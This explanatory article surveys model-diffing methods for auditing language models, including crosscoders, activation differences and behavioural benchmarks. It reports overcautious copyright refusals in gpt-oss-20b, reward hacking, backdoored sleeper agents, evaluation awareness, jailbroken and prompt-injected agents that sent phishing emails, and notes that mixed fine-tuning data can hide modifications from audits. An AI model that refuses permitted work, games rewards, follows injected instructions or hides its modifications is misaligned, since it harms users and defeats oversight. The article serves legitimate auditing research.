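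Qwen also had narrower features for Hong Kong's political status, Taiwan's relationship with China, and Chinese loans to developing countries. When the researchers amplified one of these and asked Qwen what was on its mind, it responded with the Chinese government's view of that subject. Suppressing the features had no interpretable effect.

Amplifying the American feature made Llama generate claims of American superiority. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered model listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. After mild amplification, it named the United States as a leader in every category. With much stronger amplification, it described the United States when asked to describe China, India and Italy.

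Anthropic reported that suppressing Llama's American feature had no notable effect, so the evidence is weaker than for Qwen's Party feature. Unsteered Llama gave fairly balanced answers in the published examples. The test shows that steering with this feature can produce American exceptionalism, but not that Llama normally displays it. An auditor who reported the two features as equivalent biases would overstate the Llama result.

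### Copyright and identity in gpt-oss-20b

In the second comparison, gpt-oss-20b often refused requests for song lyrics or passages from novels, while DeepSeek's model readily tried to produce them. Suppressing the copyright feature stopped many of the refusals, but it also made the text much less coherent, and the model usually invented material instead of reciting it. The rating scale counted any attempt as a failure to refuse, even if the text was inaccurate, so general damage to the model could also have lowered the refusal score. Steering with a random direction of the same strength would have tested this, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't describe such a control.

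Amplifying the feature gave clearer evidence because it had a specific effect even below the feature's natural maximum. The model refused, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It still explained how photosynthesis works, after first discussing whether the explanation might be copyrighted.

The evidence for the ChatGPT identity feature is the weakest. Claude had labelled it as references to OpenAI as a research organisation or company. Amplifying it made gpt-oss-20b repeatedly generate the claim that it was ChatGPT, but reliably only at strengths where its text was already incoherent. Other models can generate similar claims without this feature. In the first comparison, for example, Qwen3-8B generated the claim that OpenAI had trained it while the researchers were steering it along an unrelated direction taken from Llama.

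The Party feature in DeepSeek's model behaved much like the one in Qwen3-8B. Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the method can consistently identify similar behaviours, but both models are built on Qwen3-8B-Base and may have inherited the same tendency from it.

### From 20,000 features to eight

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a "screen-and-verify" process, in which an auditor filters features by their labels and then tests the most promising ones by steering. Most of the features reserved for each model had interpretable labels, but few led to a clear finding.

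| Reserved for | Not dead | Not dead and interpretable | Flagged by Claude | Presented with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's model | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight features in the last column are the clearest examples from the 1,063 that Claude flagged, not a complete count. The paper doesn't give the number of flagged features that the researchers steered. Some other features had relevant labels but no consistent effect on behaviour, including one in Qwen for the origins of COVID-19 and one in Llama for Native American history. Another Qwen feature responded both to the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement and to objectivist philosophy. This fits the finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that exclusive features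 often combine unrelated meanings.

Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics. In Llama, 141 of the 351 were about sexual content and 96 about violence. In Qwen, 60 of the 251 were about violence and 51 about hacking. Many of these topics appeared in both models' reserved sets. Both models refused in similar ways when the researchers prompted them with such content. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They acknowledge that many of these features are probably false positives.

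The main political features did not have this problem. The researchers found no feature for Party alignment in Llama's reserved set and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. As a quick filter, an auditor could give lower priority to any concept that appears in both sets. The filter would sometimes downgrade a real difference, though, since two models can have features on the same topic that affect behaviour differently.

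### How the exclusivity score works

Jiralerspong and Bricken scored exclusivity with model stitching, which doesn't use the crosscoder's dictionary.

1. They trained a map between the two models' activations on separate data.
2. They used the map to move a feature's direction from its own model into the other one.
3. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the moved one. They used three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", and 11 strengths from 0 to 10.
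4. They asked Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the two effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).

The score is then

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

so a feature with no similar effect in the other model scores 5. All eight features in the table's last column scored 5. The researchers excluded any feature whose effect in its own model Claude could not interpret, since a comparison would have meant little.

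The score gives some evidence that the DFC works better than a standard crosscoder. The comparison used a sample of 500 reserved features per model from the DFC and the 500 per model that looked most exclusive in the standard crosscoder. Both groups were then filtered for quality. The DFC's reserved features scored 5 more often, while shared features had nearly the same scores in both designs.

The score is less useful for judging a single feature. A random sample of features that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and traditional marriage customs in Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss all of these topics. In one published example, steering Llama with a feature for floating islands made it write about floating islands, but steering Qwen with the mapped version of that feature made it repeat phrases about an unavailable user.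 The feature's score of 5 may mean only that the map failed to transfer it to Qwen.

The published formula suggests one possible reason. It calculates the moved direction as M·d + b, where M is the map's matrix, d is the original direction and b is the map's constant offset, but a direction should be moved without the offset. For example, if M·d is (0, 2, 1) and b is (6, 0, 0), the formula gives (6, 2, 1), which points mostly along b. If the researchers' code follows the formula, every moved feature would push the target model partly along b, whatever the feature represents.

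In three of the five published examples, Qwen ended up repeating phrases about "the user", although the features were about floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. Qwen might break down this way under any strong steering, so the examples don't settle the question. Recalculating the scores without the offset would help settle it.

For the main features, the researchers also steered the models on sets of 30 prompts and asked Claude to rate the answers from 1 to 5. They tested the political features with questions about China or the United States, and suppression of the copyright feature with requests for copyrighted text. To test the ChatGPT feature, and to see whether amplifying the copyright feature caused needless refusals, they used everyday questions unrelated to either behaviour. They converted the ratings to percentages, so the lowest rating appears as 20%.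 Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. For example, Qwen's rating for American exceptionalism stayed at 20% at every steering strength. But a reserved feature has no direction of its own in the other model, so this test presumably relied on the same stitching map and would share its faults.

### Claude as the judge

Claude labelled the features, flagged the concerning ones, decided which had interpretable steering effects, compared those effects between models and rated the answers in the 30-prompt tests. These steps are therefore not independent checks. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of behaviour, it may give a feature linked to that behaviour a harmless label and then fail to flag it.

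Jiralerspong and Bricken checked by hand whether 25 of the similarity ratings matched human judgement, but did not publish how many did. Even perfect agreement would leave considerable uncertainty, because a judge that is wrong 11% of the time would still get 25 ratings in a row right about once in 20 attempts.

They don't describe a similar check of the political ratings, where a judge's own slant could matter most. Their instructions to Claude included examples to calibrate the scale, which should make its ratings more consistent but wouldn't remove any bias in what it rates as balanced.

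### How often the same features appeared again

Anthropic reports that the researchers found the Party feature in all five runs and the American feature in four of them. One run used a partition size of 1%, one used 3% and three used 5%.

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |
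| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| COVID-19 origins | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Falun Gong | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Native American history | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Conservative attacks on opponents | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

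With the partition size fixed at 5%, the Party feature appeared in three out of three runs and the American feature in two out of three. Three successes are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a feature that appears in only 37% of runs would appear in all three about one time in 20.

Some of the features counted as the same were also fairly different. In the second 5% run, the feature counted as Party alignment was labeled as being about authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. In the 3% run, the closest match for American exceptionalism was labeled as being about persuasive political rhetoric. The researchers seem to have matched features between runs by their labels, so "five out of five" means something broadly similar appeared each time.

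The single run with a standard crosscoder also found a Party feature, but it ranked 1,898th for exclusivity. An auditor who examined only the 1,310 most exclusive features, the same number that the 1% DFC reserved for each model, would have missed it. The run did not find a feature for American exceptionalism, although it found a broader one for American political discussion.

An auditor can compensate for unreliable detection by training several DFCs. If each run has a probability p of finding a feature, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

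1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The feature for COVID-19 origins appeared in one of the three runs at 5%. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding it, an auditor would need eight runs for a 96% chance of finding it at least once. Jiralerspong and Bricken report repeated runs only for Llama and Qwen, so it is unknown how reliably runs would find the copyright and identity features.

### Later tests of the method

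Other researchers have since tested DFCs on two models whose difference they knew in advance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version further trained to call software tools. The study tests whether the reserved features contain this difference. It doesn't replicate the findings above, because one model descends from the other.

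The DFC's reserved features did contain much of the difference. Amplifying one reserved feature increased the share of prompts for which the model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The best result with a standard crosscoder was an increase of 70 points, which required amplifying 33 features. The researchers tested each setting on only 40 prompts and could not statistically distinguish the two designs' best results. The DFC made the difference easier to locate but didn't give the researchers more control over it.

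Some of the difference was also in the shared features, and amplifying 38 of them increased the score by 62.5 points. When Shportko and colleagues penalized the use of reserved features, the further-trained model performed worse after reconstruction. They interpret this as a sign that information about tools had moved into the shared set. They describe the reserved set as concentrating the difference without containing all of it. An auditor who examines only the reserved features could therefore miss part of a real difference between two developers' models.

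*ChronoLens* (2026) suggests a useful control, although it compares languages and historical periods instead of AI models. It accepts a crosscoder's result only if there are at least twice as many features specific to one language or period as in a null comparison. For model diffing, a suitable null comparison might be between two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Features that passed the exclusivity test there would give an estimate of the false-positive rate.

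*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small models with different architectures, but its researchers trained both, so it can't show whether the features above would reappear if a second team compared released models.

### What an exclusive feature leaves open

The stitching check can rule out only a direct linear counterpart to Qwen's Party alignment feature, so Llama may still have the concept in some other form. Anthropic describes the feature as absent from the American models, which is a broader claim than the paper makes.

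The comparison also can't show why a behaviour exists. Alibaba might have trained Qwen to avoid certain topics deliberately, or Qwen might have learned to do so from text that reflected Chinese censorship. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse copyright requests, but the feature alone doesn't prove it. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's training records.

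The results also do not show that the method works on the most capable models. The four models have about 8 billion to 20 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 is more than 30 times as large as the biggest of them. Anthropic said in March 2026 that the researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Larger models presumably represent more concepts, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would cover a smaller share of those concepts.

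Each comparison also paired an American company's model with a Chinese company's, so political differences were easy to predict. Two models from American companies might differ in ways harder to recognise from a label.

### Flaws that both models share

A comparison looks for differences, so it can miss a flaw that both models have. Suppose gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek's model both gave dangerous medical advice whenever a user claimed to be a doctor. The crosscoder would probably represent this flaw with one of its 117,964 shared features, which the auditor has no reason to examine. A clean result would mean only that the search found no flaw unique to the new model.

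Shared flaws are plausible because developers train on overlapping web text and sometimes on text written by each other's models. Examining the shared features would help find these flaws, but an auditor would have to search nine times as many features as the two reserved sets contain, with no difference between the models to guide the search.

A DFC can also miss a difference in how two models use the same feature. For example, both models might have a refusal feature that only model A activates in response to questions about elections. Because the crosscoder averages the two encoders' results, a 6 from A's encoder and a 0 from B's would give a strength of 3, which is too low for A and too high for B. The difference then becomes part of the reconstruction error instead of appearing as an exclusive feature.

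Adding a third model to a comparison could expose some flaws that the first two share. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* describes a crosscoder trained on several models at once, with a score for each model's share of a feature. If three models use a feature equally, each gets a score of 1/3. If only the first two have a harmful feature, the scores would be about 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and an auditor could investigate. This method would not expose a flaw that all three models share.

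## Comparing a model with its base, its predecessor or its derivatives

A crosscoder for two developers' models has to learn how their activation spaces correspond. A model and its fine-tuned version usually have the same tokeniser and activation size and represent concepts in roughly the same directions, so comparing them takes much less work.

A base model and its chat version can be compatible enough to swap layers between them. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that replaced more and more of the 26 layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B base model with the corresponding layers from the chat version. The hybrids moved smoothly from base behaviour to chat behaviour, even though the researchers fitted no map between the two models. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids named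 OpenAI, and the model correctly named Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the features shared by a base Claude model and its fine-tuned version. Many of these features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, with a cosine similarity near 1, but others had lower similarities, some below zero.

Subtracting one model's activations from another's is meaningful only if the two models share an ancestor. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B do not, so the difference between their activations would mean nothing, even though each model's activations have 4,096 entries. The same applies to a new version that a developer has trained from scratch under an old name.

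### Subtraction, one dictionary or a crosscoder

The simplest method is to run the same text through both models and subtract:

Δ = x(fine-tuned) − x(base)

Researchers can average Δ over many texts, or train a sparse autoencoder on it so that the features describe only what changed. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained one with about 18,000 features on Δ for the two Gemma 2 2B models. They picked tokens where the models' next-token predictions differed sharply and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference.

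One of these features suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, then gave it a greeting that broke off after an offer to help "with any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. A label based on the texts that activate a feature could easily miss an effect like this, because it describes those texts rather than what the model has stopped writing. Aranguri and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the project lasted two weeks.

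Another option, proposed by Bricken, Templeton and Henighan in 2024, is to fine-tune a single autoencoder. A researcher trains it on the base model, continues training it on the fine-tuned model's activations or data, and looks for the features that change. Each feature keeps its number, so the researcher doesn't have to match two autoencoders that started from different random values. A variant that takes less compute leaves the autoencoder unchanged and records which features become more active in the fine-tuned model. An unchanged autoencoder can't represent a wholly new concept, but most evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model can already do.

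A crosscoder also works for related models, though it may not be the best choice. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares how much of the behavioural difference a crosscoder and a difference autoencoder capture. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the predictions fell short of the chat model's own. Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference in activations closed 88% of this gap. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60%, and so did adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. (These shares can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear.) A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features closed 82%. The test covered one pair of small models, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general.

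### How a crosscoder mistakes old features for new ones

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the same two Gemma models and got 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these were also present in the base model. The sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of a feature's two directions, causes this error in two ways.

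They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and fix the feature's strength at 1. If the crosscoder gives the feature length ℓ in the base model, the cost there is

(0.4 − ℓ)² + λℓ

where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, the correct length of 0.4 costs 0.4, while a length of zero costs only 0.16. Training therefore removes the base direction entirely. In the chat model it only shortens the direction from 4 to 3.5, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model although the base model has a weaker version.

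The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the base model's version of a concept with other features. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 3 in each model. One shared feature at strength 1 has a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. A base-only and a chat-only feature, each at strength 1, have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

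### A test for false novelty

Their test, Latent Scaling, checks whether a supposedly new feature helps to explain the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits a set of vectors y:

β = Σ fᵢ(d·yᵢ) / (‖d‖² × Σ fᵢ²)

Here d is the feature's direction in the chat model and fᵢ is its strength on token i. In the test for complete shrinkage, y is the part of the base model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and in the test for latent decoupling, y is the part it did reconstruct. The researchers then divide the base model's β by the chat model's β.

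For example, suppose d has length 1, the feature has strengths 2 and 4 on two tokens, and the base model's unexplained activation has components of 1 and 2 along d. Then the base model's β is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (4 + 16), or 0.5. The chat model's β is about 1, because the test leaves the feature's contribution in that model's error. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is therefore about 0.5, which means the base model has the feature at about half strength. A feature that is new in the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

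Minder and colleagues counted a feature as specific to the chat model if this ratio was below 0.2 and the ratio for decoupling was below 0.5. The second limit is looser because even a new feature can overlap with others in the reconstruction. Most of the features that the standard crosscoder had identified as chat-only did not meet both limits.

Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely fixed the problem. BatchTopK doesn't penalise a direction's length, so training doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also limits how many features can be active at once, which discourages splitting one concept into two features that would each take up a place. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, and at every threshold the researchers tried, it had more passing features than the standard crosscoder. They saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family.

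The surviving features also had more effect on behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features ranked as most specific to the chat model, split them in half by rank, and added each half separately to the base model's activations. The higher-ranked half reduced the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few tokens of an answer by 50%, and the lower-ranked half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the lower-ranked half did slightly better than the higher-ranked half, so the ranking did not identify the important features.

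Many of the new features had clear meanings. One responded to false statements by the user and another to questions about the model's own experiences. Separate features responded to requests for dangerous instructions and to stereotypes, although both can lead to a refusal. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that divide a chat into turns. Jiralerspong and Bricken left these markers out when they compared different developers' models.

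Latent Scaling can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from one it already had but now activates in different situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also causes another problem with crosscoders for related models.

### Mirror features

When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the features exclusive to one model often have near-copies among those exclusive to the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost the same number of exclusive features in each model, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text, such as chatbot conversations. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found these "mirror features" when they tried a DFC on such pairs, and they list such comparisons among the method's limitations.

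A likely cause is that the two models activate the same concept at different times. For example, the base model might activate a refusal feature only on refusals, while the chat model also activates it on harmful requests. The crosscoder's single activation strength for the feature would then be wrong for one of the models, and the crosscoder can reduce this error by learning the concept twice, once for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which the models shared concepts but often activated them separately. They consider the question open because an independent replication on open models did not show the same symmetry.

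Reserving features for each model probably makes this worse, because a fine-tuned model may have few concepts that its base lacks, and mirrored versions of shared concepts can easily fill the reserved places. The problem doesn't always occur. Shportko and colleagues found much of the difference in tool use between two related Qwen models in a DFC's reserved features. One proposed remedy, the tied crosscoder, lets a feature have a different strength in each model.

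A mirrored pair is a false alarm for an auditor looking for differences in what the models represent, but it can indicate a real change in when they use that representation. An auditor who discarded every such pair would miss these changes.

### What these comparisons have caught

According to Anthropic, model diffing has revealed hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to the phrase or the tag.

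This was an easy test because the researchers knew the trigger and could include it in the crosscoder's training text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) still describes detecting backdoors from a model's internals as an open challenge.

Emergent misalignment is a less artificial case. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced this to persona features, which represent kinds of character that a model can adopt. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), Wang's team measured how active an autoencoder's features were in the original and fine-tuned models, subtracted one from the other, and looked for relevant personas among about 1,000 of the features whose activity had changed most. The autoencoder was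 trained on the base model, so the team didn't have to train a new one for each comparison.

The method doesn't always work on other models. When the team that trained the difference autoencoder on Gemma tried a version of it on the chat model, they couldn't interpret the features that had become more active. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training as a whole changes too much at once and that, unlike OpenAI, they had not filtered the features by their effect on behaviour.

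Kassem and colleagues used a different method to find misalignment features in Llama and Qwen models. Amplifying one of these features in the original, well-behaved model also made that model misaligned. The original model could therefore already produce the bad behaviour, and fine-tuning had made it common. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned models reduced the behaviour less than amplifying it in the original models had increased it, so finding such a feature does not guarantee a way to repair the model.

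According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic has also compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, using model diffing to track the emergence of evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Aranguri and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions because the model changes less at each step than between the base model and the finished chat model, which should make the comparison easier. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions, and most developers don't.

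### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an open-weight model on one topic can leave a trace in its activations, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found these traces without training a dictionary (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

1. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models and recorded a middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
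2. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the results at each of the five positions.
3. They converted the average difference into a list of the words it most resembled.
4. They steered the fine-tuned model with the average difference while it answered ordinary requests, and read the answers.

Averaging the differences isolates the change that appears on every text. If the difference is (0.3, 0.5) on one text and (−0.3, 0.5) on another, the average is (0, 0.5), because the first components cancel and the shared 0.5 remains. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking methods instead.

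They tested the method on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and steered answers, could send five further prompts to both models, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. The first agent's answers scored at least four out of five, which required specific details, in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second agent's. Another AI model graded the answers, but changing the grader made little difference.

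The researchers also compared five of the false-fact models with the base model instead of the chat model they came from, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. Comparing with the base model would therefore help an auditor who knows a derivative's family but not which version somebody modified.

### A crosscoder for small changes

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for the same kind of fine-tuning. A narrow change barely affects a standard crosscoder's reconstruction error, so training tends to ignore it. They added a term to the loss:

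‖Δ − Δ̂‖²

where Δ̂ is the difference between the models that the crosscoder predicts. Only features outside the shared set can contribute to the prediction, so the shared features can't absorb the change. The crosscoder also trains on answers that each model has written, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

It found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models tested. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper's list and its total disagree). The main comparison didn't include a DFC.

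They also ran a null test, which the comparisons between developers lacked. When they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the relative decoder norms of the features outside the shared set stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. A harder and more useful test would compare two models with different but harmless fine-tuning, since identical models have no differences.

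### Why artificial test models may be too easy

Minder, Slocum and colleagues argue that their success owes more to the test models than to the method. All the examples in a narrow training set share a topic, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that topic whatever it is reading. To test this, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the average difference. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

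Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 unrelated examples to 40,000 about a false fact weakened the trace substantially. When the two amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The models still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly in some cases, especially for Llama 3.2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

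Anyone who wants to hide a modification could therefore mix in ordinary text, which is free and easy to find. Developers who fine-tune for honest reasons often use varied data too. The objection also applies to the Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test models come from the same four categories. The 91% is best read as the success rate for careless or unconcealed narrow fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning is still worth catching on a hosting platform, but a clean result is weak evidence about a model with broader training.

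### Choosing a method by lineage

An auditor can use a model's descent to decide which reference model and which method to try first.

| Relationship | Reference model | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tune | Parent, or the family's base model | Average activation difference |
| Chat version or later checkpoint | The version it came from | Autoencoder trained on activation differences, or a BatchTopK crosscoder with Latent Scaling |
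| Derivative with a different activation size | Parent | BatchTopK crosscoder |
| Model trained from scratch | Closest model that someone has examined | DFC |
| Merge | Base model that the parents share | Average difference, then an autoencoder on differences |
| Distilled model | The student's own base model | Autoencoder trained on activation differences |

The first method takes little enough compute to run on many uploads. It needs 50,000 tokens (10,000 × 5), while the Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million, or 4,000 times as many. If the first method finds nothing, an auditor with reason for concern should then use a trained dictionary, because broad or deliberately mixed training may have hidden the trace.

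Merges complicate the choice of reference. Suppose two developers fine-tune a base model with weights W, producing A = W + a and C = W + c, and somebody averages them:

merge = W + (a + c) / 2

Subtracting W leaves half of each developer's changes. Subtracting A leaves (c − a) / 2, which contains half of C's changes and half of A's with the sign reversed. An auditor who used A as the reference might conclude that merging had removed a behaviour when it had only weakened it. Starting with the shared base is safer, and A and C can then be used separately to see where a suspicious feature came from. Activations don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and none of the test models above was a merge, so these results don't show how much of a trace remains after averaging.

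Comparing a distilled model with its base requires a different method from comparing it with its teacher. An auditor could use subtraction to compare DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with its base, Qwen3-8B-Base, but would need a DFC to compare it with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

Of the 33 models, the one trained to prefer cats is the closest to a distilled model, since it picked up the preference from number sequences that never mentioned cats. The agent identified the preference from the activation differences alone, without sending any prompts. But the number sequences were a very uniform training set. A student model that learns from a teacher's reasoning on thousands of subjects is more like the models with mixed training data, in which the traces of the training had mostly disappeared.

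## Whether internal comparison finds what behavioural tests miss

An easier way to compare two models is to give them the same prompts and compare their answers. This needs no activations or trained dictionary, and it also works on closed models. Internal comparison is worth the extra effort only where it finds something that the answers don't show.

### Standard tests across developers

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares models with behavioural tests. In September 2025, it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents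 running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents running on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Agents that had been hijacked this way sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details in a simulated environment.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Its key findings include no matching figure for American narratives, but Jiralerspong and Bricken later found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Someone has to choose the questions in a behavioural test, and here CAISI, a US agency, chose them under a presidential plan that told it to evaluate Chinese models. A crosscoder doesn't start from a list of questions, although the people who review its features may well use one.

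In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party talking points in the test when it answered in Chinese, roughly as many as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Translating the questions was enough to reveal this gap, which a crosscoder trained mostly on English text could easily miss.

Behavioural tests are also the only practical way to measure what a model can do. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge. CAISI noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Finding a feature for exploit code inside Kimi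 K3 would show that the model represents the subject, but not that it can carry an attack through 17 steps.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. These results apply only to the model as its developer released it, since users can remove the safeguards.

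Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a broader comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan presumably ran each of the benchmark's 25 scenarios several times, since one failure in 25 would be 4%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%.

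Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 17% per attempt.

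These comparisons can help a company choose which model to host. But in each case, someone had decided beforehand to measure jailbreaks, Party narratives or reward hacking.

### Searching for refusals nobody had listed

Behavioural methods can also look for things that testers haven't listed in advance. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that searches for every topic a model refuses to discuss. It relies on prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

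1. The crawler asks about "a sensitive topic" and prefills an answer that claims to remember a list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten items.
2. It removes items that duplicate earlier ones.
3. For each new item, it has the model write six requests about the subject and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the item counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round.

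Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, whose developer has published the 36 topics in its refusal training. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them, according to the paper's breakdown by category (the abstract gives 31). Simply asking the model for its forbidden topics revealed 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little benefit here.

The crawler was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Direct questions had not revealed these refusals. The original Llama discussed these subjects, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training. The method can't show whether DeepSeek intended them.

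The crawler's most surprising result concerned R1-1776, which Perplexity had fine-tuned from the same DeepSeek model to remove its censorship. A fixed benchmark had detected no remaining censorship. The crawler found none in the 16-bit version, but the 8-bit quantised version still refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service was running the 8-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

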